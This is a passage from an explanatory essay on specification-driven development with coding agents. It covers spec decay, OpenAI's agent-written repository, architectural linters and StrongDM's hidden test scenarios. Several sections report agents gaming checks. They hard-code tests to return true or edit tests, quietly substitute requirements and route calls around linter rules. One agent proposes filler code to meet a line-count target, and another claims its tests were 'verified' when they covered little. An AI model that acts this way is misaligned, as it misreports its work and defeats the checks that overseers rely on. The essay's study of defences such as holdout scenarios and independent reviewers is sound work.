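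A spec-first document takes the least work, because nobody has to maintain it, and it is the most common type in public projects. Agarwal and colleagues examined 266 active projects and found that 81.5% of specification files had no recorded changes after they were added. Even among OpenSpec's lasting specifications, 47% had none. The real rate of revision is somewhat higher, because the count misses changes made before a file was moved.

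The spec-anchored form gives the next agent an up-to-date description of the software only if people maintain it. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways it fails. In implementation drift, the specification sets a limit of 14 days, but the agent builds 30. In spec decay, the manager changes the limit to 30 and the agent updates the code, but the specification still says 14. An automatic check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but it can't determine which number the manager wants. Decay also spreads between documents. The waiting-list specification may assume that no customer returns a ticket after two weeks, and somebody changing the refund period might not think to check it.

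Specifications go out of date more easily when they contain technical detail. Both OpenSpec and Spec Kit instruct users to keep the design out of the specification, yet 77.6% of the specifications in the sample included technical detail. Three quarters of those named particular pieces of code, files or library versions, and such references can become wrong when somebody reorganises the code, even if customers notice no difference. Some people included the detail because they didn't trust the agent with a difficult part, and others because they had to explain internal systems that the agent couldn't have known about.

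In the spec-as-source form, the code is always generated from the specification, so nobody has to keep the two consistent. Tessl's framework, which was in private testing when Böckeler tried it in 2025, even put a notice against editing at the top of the code. A compiler translates the same program the same way each time, but an agent may not. If the agent made its five refund guesses afresh with every build, at 90% each, two builds would agree on all five only 37% of the time. Agents probably repeat their guesses more often than that, but a customer could still lose a £3 fee because the theatre regenerated the site.

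Böckeler compares this form with model-driven development, an earlier method in which programmers drew up formal models and generated code from them. It never became popular for business software because it was too rigid and took too much work. Prose specifications are much easier to write, but programmers lose the tools that could check a formal model for completeness and consistency.

### Whether specifications improve the result

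*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), a review from September, found too few benchmarks for testing whether software built this way meets its requirements. The existing trials mostly favour specifications. *SpecFirst* (2026) added a step in which the agent worked out and wrote down a program's behaviour before coding. On 200 tasks, this raised the rate of passing tests by between 6.9% and 21.3%, depending on which of four models was used. The agents also started coding earlier and coded for longer stretches, instead of alternating between coding and investigation. However, they could discover the right behaviour by probing. An agent can't discover the right refund rule that way, because only the manager would know it, and the manager may not have decided on one.

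*CodeSpec* (2026) tested executable specifications, which a computer can run as checks on the agent's work. Agents passed 70.7% of tests and completed nine tasks with these specifications, compared with 62.6% and seven without them. Removing only the checks on behaviour hurt performance more than removing only those on the program's structure, though with so few completed tasks the difference may not mean much.

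Even when a requirement is clear, an agent may substitute something else that it judges good enough. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that gives the agent the role of an adviser, has it report any requirement it has concluded could be handled differently, and then makes it reconsider. With this method, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate rose from 43.4% to 49.6%. Asking the agent without giving it the adviser's role brought no improvement. Asking it to check its plan for mistakes raised the rate only to 44.2%, probably because the agent didn't regard its substitution as a mistake.

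Some results that seem to support spec-driven development test something else. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports a gain of 0.15 points on a five-point quality scale over 128 runs, but the gain came from giving extra checks against the codebase to agents that worked from specifications either way. More background text doesn't necessarily help, since general context files made no measurable difference to correctness in the 288 runs of *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026). Piskala mentions studies in which errors fell by up to 50%, but people had refined the specifications in those studies, and most of the files in public projects probably had less attention.

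Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of their 114 projects and compared the best third with the worst. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of recorded changes in the best third and 20.4% in the worst. But the better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three, so they may have needed fewer fixes because they were better run. The results for bugs per line of code were mixed, and the researchers treat the whole comparison as a source of hypotheses.

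Specifications also take time and money. One team on Reddit, quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, found that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct requests and took about twice as long. The team couldn't show that the code was better. The overhead can be far too large for small jobs. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a minor bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Most practitioners in the interviews therefore used specifications mainly for large new features. Most also thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models.

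Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of writing a specification may come from the person thinking the problem through, rather than from the agent having the document. They propose a trial with three groups: one would write a specification and give it to the agent, one would write a specification but withhold it, and one would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, the theatre manager could get the same benefit by spending an hour on a list of questions and then making a well-informed request.

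### Students whose agents wrote the specification too

That explanation would also mean that much of the benefit disappears when an agent writes the specification and nobody reads it closely. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed tool users and found that most read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of a specification.

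*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, November 2026) describes students who worked this way. Eighteen pairs on an elective course at a Latin American university had one week to build and publish an application with agents. They had to write a specification with verifiable acceptance criteria before building each part, and the application had to contain at least 100,000 lines of code. The researchers examined the history of every project and surveyed 33 of the 36 students.

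Agents submitted 69% of the 277 specifications. Students declared only 1% as handwritten, and the remaining 30% had no declared author. One request to an agent read "you can write the spec". The documents looked good, since 86% contained acceptance criteria, and those submitted by agents were more complete than those with no declared author. Yet only 13 students (39%) believed they could describe in writing what a system must do, with verifiable criteria. A third felt that the specification was truly theirs, and about half agreed that it described the system they had wanted.

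An agent could guess all five refund answers in the same way and write them up as five tidy criteria. The guesses would then be in the specification instead of the code, where the manager could correct each one in a few seconds. But a manager who never read the specification would be no better off than with the original sentence. The students seldom went back to their specifications and edited only 12% of them after coding had begun. One student recalled that the tests kept passing even though the agent had not built some of the specified requirements.

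The 100,000-line target was itself an acceptance criterion, and very easy to check. Only three pairs met it, all with generated code that their applications never used. In one application, 742 of the 137,733 lines were real code. Its agent had suggested generating the rest when a student asked how to reach the target. In another project the agent warned that such filler would be deceptive, but the pair added it anyway and later rewrote the project's history to backdate its specifications.

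The 39% figure is the students' opinion of their own ability, and it comes from one course with an extreme target and a short deadline. Lack of practice may explain much of it, because only four of the 33 students had often written a specification for an agent before. For future courses, Pinto and colleagues suggest that students submit their own first draft before an agent edits it, or record what they changed in the agent's draft and why. They also suggest changing the requirements midway so that students have to revise what they wrote.

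## Designing a system that agents can work in

The refund criteria specify what the theatre's site must do, but not where the 14-day check belongs in the code or which parts may contact the payment company. A programmer who has maintained the site for years knows these things from memory. Ghimire and Damian (2026) point out in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* that an agent starts every session with no memory of the project. It has only what it finds in the repository and what somebody gives it. The designer still chooses the parts and their boundaries, but now also has to build the documents, checks and tools that keep agents within those boundaries.

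### OpenAI's repository without handwritten code

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started an empty repository and agreed that nobody would write any of its code by hand. Codex generated the first files, including the instructions for later agents, from a few templates. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and the rate rose as the team grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product. Lopopolo, a member of the team, estimates that the work took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, but there is no handwritten version to compare it with.

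In *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an April 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Lopopolo recalls that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than coding by hand. When Codex could not build a feature, the engineers split it into smaller pieces, worked out which tool, document or constraint was missing, and had Codex add it. For example, after a missing timeout caused an alarm, Lopopolo had Codex add the timeout and change the team's reliability document to require one on every network call.

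### A short index in place of a long manual

Coding agents usually load an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, at the start of a session. The team first put all its guidance into one large file, which took up space that the agent needed for the task and the code. So many rules were marked as important that the agent missed some that mattered. Outdated rules stayed in the file, and because it was one long block of prose, the team had no good way to check it automatically.

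The engineers cut the file to about 100 lines, which point to a folder of design documents, plans, known problems and quality grades for each part of the application. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated documents. An agent also regularly compares the documents with the code and proposes corrections.

The folder has to include decisions that people normally leave in a chat thread. If the theatre's staff agree over lunch that only the ticketing part may count free seats, agents won't have access to that decision until somebody writes it in the repository.

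Evidence from other projects supports only part of this. Ghimire and Damian checked the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects against their code and estimate that about 98% of the statements about file and folder locations were correct. When a code change made such a statement wrong, somebody corrected or removed it in 61% of cases, usually as part of the same change. Lopopolo's complaint that a big manual "rots instantly" is therefore too strong for statements about locations, although the researchers followed most of them for less than two months.

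It is less clear that an index makes agents more successful. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which agents followed explicit instructions well but did not benefit from repository overviews. An overview may be more useful in a repository of a million lines, but OpenAI has published no comparison.

### Layers, and rules that a machine enforces

Instruction files were much less accurate about rules than about locations. Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 dependency rules, which state what one part of a program may use from another. They confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One file banned a library from the project's business code, which already imported it in 107 places. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Many of these teams seem to have described the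 architecture they wanted rather than the one they had. A new colleague who noticed such a contradiction would ask about it, but an agent is left with an instruction that conflicts with the existing code.

OpenAI's team enforces its design rules with linters, programs that inspect code without running it, which Codex also wrote. Every business area of the application has the same six layers, from data definitions at one end to screens at the other, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Shared functions such as login come in through a single interface. The linters reject any other connection.

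Böckeler, whose tests of specification tools came up earlier, gives a real example of such a rule in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). It comes from a small analytics dashboard in which services do the main work and clients fetch data from outside systems. Services may use clients, but clients may not use services. If the theatre adopted the same rule, it would stop one bad change like this:

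```
ALLOWED      web page -> refund service -> payment client

BAD CHANGE   The agent puts the 14-day check in the payment client,
             which now has to import the refund service:
             payment client -> refund service

CHECK        The linter finds the import and rejects the change.

MESSAGE      "Clients must not depend on services. Put rules about
             refunds in the refund service."

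CORRECTION   The agent moves the 14-day check to the refund service.
             The payment client only sends the money.

CHECK        The linter finds no forbidden import and passes the change.
```

Without the rule, the site might still have worked and passed every test. But the two parts would depend on each other, so a later change to the refund period could break ordinary ticket sales. The next agent would also find a bad example to copy.

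The message is there because an agent told only "import not allowed" has to guess at the fix. Böckeler saw by accident how much the wording matters. The linter also limited things like file length and complexity, and the agent could raise a limit slightly if it judged a rewrite unnecessary. It did this often for only one limit, the number of branches in a function. Böckeler later discovered that this was the limit whose message had no guidance on when to make an exception.

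Lopopolo writes that companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. In the interview, Lopopolo says the application has about 500 packages, far more than seven people would normally need, because each engineer directs agents that do the work of 10 to 50 people. The boundaries stop them from getting in each other's way. Inside a boundary, agents have a lot of freedom. For instance, the team requires Codex to check the form of any data that enters the system but lets it choose which library to use.

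A linter can only enforce what it can detect. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), six models built the same task-management program under rules about which parts could communicate. In 11 of 90 trials, the automatic check found no violation, but an AI judge that read the code rated it low on compliance with the rules. Some agents had routed a forbidden call through a third part of the program. Others had passed one part to another when the program started, which needs no forbidden import. The theatre's payment client could get the refund service in the same way, and the linter would not flag it.

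Rules also make the work harder. Canedo cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which extra architectural constraints lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks. That is a good reason to save strict rules for boundaries that would be hard to repair later.

### An application the agent can run and observe

As Codex got faster, the team ran out of time to test its work. The engineers therefore made it easy to start a separate copy of the application for each change, and gave Codex browser tools to operate the screens and take snapshots of them. Each copy has its own logs and performance measurements, which disappear when the task ends. Given a request such as "start in under 800 milliseconds", Codex could measure the application's startup time, correct the code and measure again. Single runs often last more than six hours, many of them while the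 engineers are asleep.

Codex can now take a bug from report to merged fix. It reproduces the bug, records a video of it, changes the code, then operates the application again and records a second video. The engineers also had to adapt their tools to the models. A newer version of Codex was less likely to wait for slow commands, so they reworked the build system until it finished in under a minute.

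Agents also took over most of the code review. At first the agent that had written a change accepted every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes were revised repeatedly without progress. The team then allowed the writer to postpone or reject comments and told reviewers to lean towards accepting changes. By April 2026, people did most of their reviewing after the code was merged. A person still has to approve a short trial of the application before each release. Lopopolo also says the product isn't infrastructure that has to run almost without interruption, so a mistake does less harm than it would in a payment system.

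### Drift and the Friday clean-up

Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. If one agent writes its own function for formatting dates, the next may copy it instead of using the shared one, and the code drifts from the intended design. The team used to spend every Friday repairing what it called "AI slop", but could not keep up.

They replaced most of that work with written "golden principles" and background agents that run on a schedule. One principle is to prefer shared functions to new ones, and another forbids code that guesses the structure of incoming data. The agents look for code that breaks the principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests to fix it. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute. Lopopolo compares the method to paying off a high-interest loan in small instalments.

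Benchmarks suggest that repeated checks do more for code quality than good advice at the start. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Instructions about quality gave them a better starting point but did not slow the decline, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gave agents reports on overly complex functions as they worked, and on that benchmark they edited 87–94% of the functions in the reports. The code became less tangled for all four models on two benchmarks, but on a third the improvement was clear for only two models. The code in both tests was far smaller than OpenAI's repository.

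### Whether the design will last

Lopopolo writes that the team does not know how a system's architectural coherence will change over the years when agents write all of its code. The team also doesn't know where human judgment helps most, or how better models will change the arrangement. Lopopolo also warns readers not to expect the same results without a similar investment in structure and tools.

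The repository is now about 15 months old, and later accounts mostly describe its output. In January 2026, with a newer model, the rate rose to five to ten pull requests per engineer per day. By mid-year it had reached 70 per engineer per week, according to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a second-hand summary. ZenML compares that with 3.5 a week, but OpenAI's original figure was 3.5 a day, so the increase is about fourfold, not twentyfold.

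In an April follow-up, extracted on OODA Loop, the OpenAI team reports that the approach had worked but that switching between agents then overloaded engineers. The team built Symphony, a program that gives every open task on a project board its own agent. Help Net Security reports that some OpenAI teams merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with it. None of these figures measures whether the design has stayed coherent. A messy design could even raise the number of pull requests if it made one small improvement take several.

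Lopopolo said in the interview that he had often lost track of what the code looked like, and once did not know that a colleague had replaced the tool Codex used to operate the application. The replacement worked better, and Codex simply used it. This suggests that the system's parts were well separated, since the colleague could replace a whole part without disturbing the rest. It also means that Lopopolo, a leader of the project, could not have vouched for its design from memory. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day to share what has changed.

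### Böckeler's criticism

A week after OpenAI's post, Böckeler (2026) responded in *Harness Engineering*, published on the website of Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design. Böckeler observes that all the measures serve internal quality, meaning how easy the code is to change, and that the post doesn't explain how the team checks that the application does what it should. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI-written code is maintainable.

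The first objection is a little too harsh, because Codex does use the application to check its fixes, and people turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria. But OpenAI doesn't report how often wrong behaviour got through. Other teams that don't read their code, such as the one at the security company StrongDM, put most of their effort into preventing this.

Böckeler also doubts that the method suits older software. Adding strict rules to an old codebase could be like running an analysis tool on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by warnings. A longer article that replaced the memo, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), concludes that a harness is "most needed where it is hardest to build". Ghimire and Damian found a small version of this problem, since most of the code that broke the rules existed before them. They suggest that a team write down the target, the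 current exceptions and the direction of change. If the theatre's old site already had nine forbidden connections, the linter could list those nine as exceptions and reject any new ones.

### The condition of an agent-built dashboard

Böckeler's analytics dashboard is far smaller than OpenAI's application, but the later state of its code is better documented. Böckeler rebuilt it from scratch with agents, gave them hardly any written guidance on code quality, and relied on automatic checks. Böckeler added the layer rules about halfway through, after the folders had become untidy. The agent used the rules to clean up, broke them a handful of times afterwards, and corrected itself each time.

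With most of the dashboard built, Böckeler had an AI model review the whole design. The review found serious problems that the rules had missed:

- Three parts of the server that handled requests were almost identical, so any general change had to be made three times.
- Two pages fetched data in the same way, but the agent had invented a different way for the third.
- Every level of the program passed along the same few values separately. Böckeler had already noticed that a change to how users pick dates affected more than 40 files.
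- Some login code, which substituted sample data when nobody was logged in, sat in a part meant only for connecting other parts.

None of this breaks a rule about imports. Böckeler concluded that the agent had been adding to the program's design debt, and that nobody would have stopped it without expert reviewers or AI design reviews. A second run of the same review found a problem the first had missed, so one clean report is weak evidence of a sound design.

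### What agents design well and badly

Agents are good at following a given architecture. In Canedo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same design in five formats, from plain prose to formal diagrams, and its average marks stayed between 8.33 and 8.50 out of 10. The format mattered much more for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built only a third of the required functions from prose, but all of them from typed definitions that it could copy into the code.

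Agents also seldom break boundaries that the code already respects. Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in 14 of the 7,480 commits that could have caused one. The rate was 0.29% for commits with traces of an agent and 0.16% for the rest, but 14 cases are too few to show a real difference.

Agents do worse when they have to design the architecture themselves. In three further trials, Canedo gave Sonnet 4.6 only the functional requirements. It produced a working program every time, but each had a flat structure in which everything shared one store of data. Its average mark fell from 8.42 to 5.08. Much of that drop is unfair to the agent, because the judge compared its work with a design the agent had never seen, and a flat structure may be fine for such a small program. But the separate mark for code quality also fell, from 9.00 to 7.33.

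Conflicts between a rule and a requirement also cause trouble. In Canedo's program, a new comment on a task had to notify the person assigned to it, but a rule barred the part that handled comments from looking up that person in the part that stored the name. The best solutions had a third part pass the name along when somebody posted the comment. In some other trials, the agent broke the rule without saying so. A good specification would have included a warning about the conflict, which is another reason to have somebody read the plan before the agent starts.

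Even small differences in a request can change the design. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues in which changing only the wording led agents to structure programs differently for the same task. It also compares two architectures and finds that no instruction in the prompt changed one of them, but an AI reviewer that considered which pieces of code belonged together did. Similarly, Böckeler got the most useful advice on the dashboard from a model that reviewed the design as a separate job.

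Canedo's strongest models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, are now well behind the best, and newer ones may well choose better structures unprompted. Lopopolo said in April that models had become better at proposing new building blocks when they got stuck, but still needed the most help with the hardest reorganisations of existing code and with turning an idea for a completely new product into something usable. According to ZenML, the team still had people review complex plans and interface definitions before agents built from them.

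## Checking software by what it does instead of reading it

Three engineers at StrongDM, whose software controls access to businesses' computer systems, went further than OpenAI's team. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives their two rules, which are that people must not write code and must not review it. Co-founder Justin McCarthy started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025, and they gave up handwritten code within the first hour.

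They thought this might work because the models had improved. McCarthy writes that before late 2024, errors built up over a long run until the program collapsed. With a version of Claude 3.5 that Anthropic released in October 2024, correct work began to build up instead. Security software is still a surprising choice for the experiment, as Willison remarks in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), because a fault could let the wrong person into a customer's systems.

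### How agents got round the tests

The agents did not get very far until the team added tests, and then they started taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that simply returns "true". Suppose the theatre has only two tests for its refund rule, both for customers who cancel in time:

```
TEST 1   Bought 1 March, cancelled 3 March.    Expected: true
TEST 2   Bought 1 March, cancelled 10 March.   Expected: true

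CODE     refund_allowed(bought, cancelled):
             return true

RESULT   Both tests pass, and a customer who cancels in June
         gets a refund.
```

A third test with a June cancellation would expose the shortcut, but an agent could pass that one with a special case for June. It could also edit the test, since the tests are in the same codebase as the program. Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem as long as the agent can see how the team will judge its work.

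*SpecBench* (2026) measures the effect on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. Agents can see the tests of single features, but the tests that combine features are hidden. According to the summary in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones, and the gap grew with the size of the code. Some of the programs even had the test inputs hard-coded. At the theatre, refunds and family discounts might each pass their own tests but go wrong when a family returns two of its four tickets.

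### Scenarios and satisfaction

StrongDM judged the software by scenarios, which are often kept outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, the examples that developers keep out of training to check later whether a model generalizes beyond its training examples. Willison compares them to an outside team of testers, which is effective but expensive.

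In one scenario for the theatre, a customer might buy four tickets on a phone, return two the next day, check the card for the £80 refund, and then try to get in with the other two. An agent plays the customer, and a language model judges whether a real customer would have been satisfied. The team's overall measure, which it calls satisfaction, is the share of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If agents run 50 scenarios ten times each and the judge accepts 480 of the 500 runs, satisfaction is 96%.

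StrongDM uses a percentage because much of its software itself contains language models, so the same request can produce a different result each time. But an average can hide a complete failure. The 20 bad runs might be scattered over many scenarios, or they might all come from two scenarios that fail every time. In the second case, the theatre could have 96% satisfaction and never refund anyone who paid with a gift voucher.

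StrongDM's *The Principles* describes the process as a loop. A person starts it with a specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. Agents build the software and run it under conditions as close to real use as possible. The results go back to the agents, and the loop continues until the scenarios pass and keep passing.

### Working copies of Slack and Okta

The team was building software that manages permissions across other companies' services. Thousands of test runs on the real services would exceed their usage limits, cost money and look like an attack, so the team had agents build working copies of six of them: the login service Okta, the chat program Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets.

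As Willison understood the method, the team gave an agent the public documentation for a service's API (the set of requests that other programs can send it) and had the agent build an imitation. Taylor later explained that they aimed for full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, which are ready-made code for sending those requests. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compared each copy with the live service until they stopped finding differences. In the Slack copy, Willison saw a stream of simulated employees introducing themselves before asking for access to other systems.

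With such copies, agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour and try failures that would be dangerous on a live service. The theatre could test what happens when the payment company takes a customer's money but loses the connection before confirming the payment. The copies are also easier to check than StrongDM's own product, because the right answer to any request is whatever the real Slack returns. A copy can still differ from Slack in a way that nobody tested, or go out of date when Slack changes.

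This method uses a lot of computing. McCarthy recommends that a team spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and says he would find the method far less interesting at that price.

### StrongDM after February 2026

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on March 5, 2026, a month after McCarthy's post, as Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. By June, Taylor and Chauhan had left to found a company that helps others build such factories, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026). The newsletter's author had doubted that anyone could produce good software this way. After the two founders gave a demonstration, the author described the feeling of watching "my idea of software engineering die",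 but had still not fully accepted the method.

A demonstration can't show how software holds up over years of use. McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction score or count of the faults that customers found. StrongDM published some of its work, including a program of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversations. It also released its coding agent as three specification documents with no code, for readers to give to their own agents.

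Other teams have taken up the idea. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) describes an open-source factory that reproduces reported bugs, turns them into tested pull requests and reviews changes. Its makers use it for much of their daily work, and it built a Rust version of their main product. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) recounts how the company Imprint tried several other ways of using agents that year before considering a factory.

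Leaving code unread has also gone wrong. Osmani reports that Dex Horthy ran a fully automated software factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code, then needed painstaking manual debugging to find a major failure. Osmani would leave code unread only where checks are easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, and would keep people reviewing login systems and billing. By that rule, StrongDM's product was among those that most needed human review.

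### The test oracle problem

The test oracle problem is that for much software, nobody has an easy and reliable way to determine the right output. The problem hardly arises for a program that adds up ticket prices, since anyone can do the sum, but it is much harder for a site that has to treat customers as the manager would want.

When the same agent writes the code and the expected answers, both come from the same reading of the specification. If the agent wrongly thinks refunds include the booking fee, the site refunds £43 and the test passes, because £43 is also the expected answer. Sion and April place such mistakes in four gaps between what people want and what the software does in use.

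| Gap between | Example at the theatre | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| What people want and the specification | The specification has no rule for shows that the theatre cancels | A person's judgment |
| The specification and the program | The site refunds £43 instead of £40 | Tests or proofs based on the specification |
| The specification and the tests the agent sees | The visible tests cover only single tickets | Tests that the agent can't see |
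| The assumed conditions and the real ones | The payment company changes its system | Monitoring in use |

StrongDM's scenarios mainly address the third gap. They can also help with the first if the person who writes them knows what users want, but an agent that drafts scenarios from a faulty specification will copy the faults into them.

Many tests written by agents do little or nothing to check whether a program's output is correct. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files from pull requests by five coding agents. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained no explicit check or only a weak one, such as whether the program returned anything. That figure overstates the problem, because a small edit to an existing file may leave strong checks elsewhere in it. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for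 OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better. Even a strong check can compare the output with the wrong answer.

An agent's report is a poor substitute for checking what the tests cover. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent that said its tests were "generated and verified" when they had exercised only 31% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take at each decision.

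The program that runs the tests can also be wrong. After their experiment, Sion and April discovered that their test program had called some tests incorrectly, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. In one run, the agent building the software had already identified the cause and refused to change its code. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system that AI wrote and built with an AI-written compiler, recommends trying each check on a working system first. It warns that a clean-up command can shut down the test along with leftover processes, which looks exactly like a broken system. It also recommends testing the whole system, because booting the operating system revealed defects that none of the compiler's tests had covered.

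### What 300 passed scenarios show

Suppose the theatre's site passes 300 different scenarios without a failure, and that the oracle judges each one correctly. If the true chance of failure in a situation is p, the chance of passing all 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p = 1%, that comes to 4.9%. A site that failed 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 scenarios, so the theatre can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of passed scenarios gives roughly the same limit. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the theatre would need about 30,000 passes in a row, which would take a few hours at the speed StrongDM reports.

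This reasoning covers only situations like those in the sample. Suppose 2% of real orders use gift vouchers, no scenario includes one, and the site mishandles every voucher. The real failure rate is then at least 2%, and 30,000 more scenarios without vouchers wouldn't reveal it. Repeating one scenario 300 times shows only how reliably the site handles that situation.

A language model judge that misses failures also weakens the result. If it detects only half of them, 300 passes put the failure rate below about 2% instead of 1%.

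In StrongDM's loop, agents keep receiving results from the same scenarios and stop when everything passes. This in effect fits the software to those scenarios, even though the agents never see them, so the calculation no longer applies. The theatre would need 300 new scenarios for a final check. Sion and April limit what the building agent can learn about the tests by giving it only the input that caused a failure, what the program did and which guarantee it broke, and withholding the test code.

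### Agents that check other agents

A second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them, or 100. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of the first one's 100, so 10 flaws (1%) get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses are shared, 50 flaws (5%) get past both. A third reviewer with the same blind spots would miss those 50 too.

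Sion and April cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail in the same places. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises this risk of shared failures as an objection to StrongDM's method, because language models both write the code and judge whether it works.

Sion and April tested how much it helps to have tests written by agents that did not build the software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them. Other agents, with no memory of the building session, then wrote their own tests. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

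| Who wrote the tests | What the agent saw | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Everything | 85.1% |
| Same model, new session | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, new session | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Same model, new session | Specification first, then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, new session | Specification first, then the code | 85.1% |

The builder's code was correct in all 15 runs, but its tests left out some subtle cases. On one service, the builder correctly tied payment requests to the user, so that a retry after logging in again would not charge the user twice. It never tested this, so a later change could have broken it without any test failing. When this fault was deliberately planted in the code, a new session of the same model sometimes caught it.

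GPT-5.5 didn't catch any fault more often than the new Claude session did, so using a model from another company added nothing here. This compares only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may just have been weaker at the task. The experiment also couldn't show what happens when the builder and checker misunderstand a specification in the same way, because the builder never misunderstood it.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gives a better reason to use different agents. Codex examined 20,375 programs that official test suites had accepted and found real bugs in 589 of them. Five agents together found bugs in 906, so the other four caught at least 317 that Codex had missed. Part of that gain may come from making more attempts. The agents could also compare each program with a correct solution, which the theatre would not have.

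Extra checking also produces false alarms. With the specification-first method, the new Claude session's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases, and still in eight after Sion and April repaired their test program. They therefore want a person to see the disputed evidence, not just a verdict. Agents that worked from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, though no agent asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents.

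Checking takes time as well. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), Osmani reports on a small software factory that added features to a film application. A search feature took 7 minutes and had no rejections, while a favourites feature took 56 minutes, was rejected twice and involved a decision by a person.

### Deliberately planted faults

Programmers can test their tests by planting faults in the code. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, the tests don't detect that mistake.

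The theatre's five refund criteria show why this is useful. If a tool changes the refund period from 14 days to 15, the site still passes all five. The first requires the site to accept a cancellation at 23:00 on the last day, but none requires it to refuse one after the deadline. The team would need to add a sixth criterion requiring the site to refuse a cancellation at 00:30 on 16 March for tickets bought on 1 March. An agent can write that test once the undetected fault reveals the omission.

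Tests can score high on simple faults and still miss more realistic ones. In Sion and April's study, the builder's own tests caught 95.2% of the automatic changes on the median service, but only 85.1% of the more realistic planted faults. Automatic tools mostly alter one small operation at a time, while the faults the tests missed involved interactions, such as a payment request that outlasts a login session. The percentage caught is therefore a good guide to how well tests catch real faults only if the planted faults resemble them.

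### Machine-checked proofs

A test examines one case at a time, but a proof can cover every case. The theatre might want to prove that no seat ever has two holders. The proof would start before any tickets are sold, when the statement is obviously true. It would then show that each possible action (selling a ticket, accepting a return, offering the seat to the next customer or letting an offer expire) keeps the statement true if it was true before. So no sequence of actions, however long, can give a seat two holders.

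An agent can write both the code and the proof, and a proof assistant, a program that accepts only valid logical steps, checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the agent or read the proof, but someone does have to read the statement being proved, because an agent could prove something weaker than the theatre needs. For example, a proof that assumes the site handles one request at a time would be valid but would not cover two returns that arrive together.

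A proof can therefore show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. A site can provably refund £43 to everyone who cancels within 14 days, even if the manager wanted to keep the £3 fee. Sion and April would accept a proof in place of tests for critical guarantees where the code is suitable. They didn't try this in their study, so it provides no evidence on how often agents can prove useful things about ordinary business software. A rule about seats is a promising candidate for proof because the theatre can state it exactly, unlike "customers find the site easy to use".

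### The comparison with compilers

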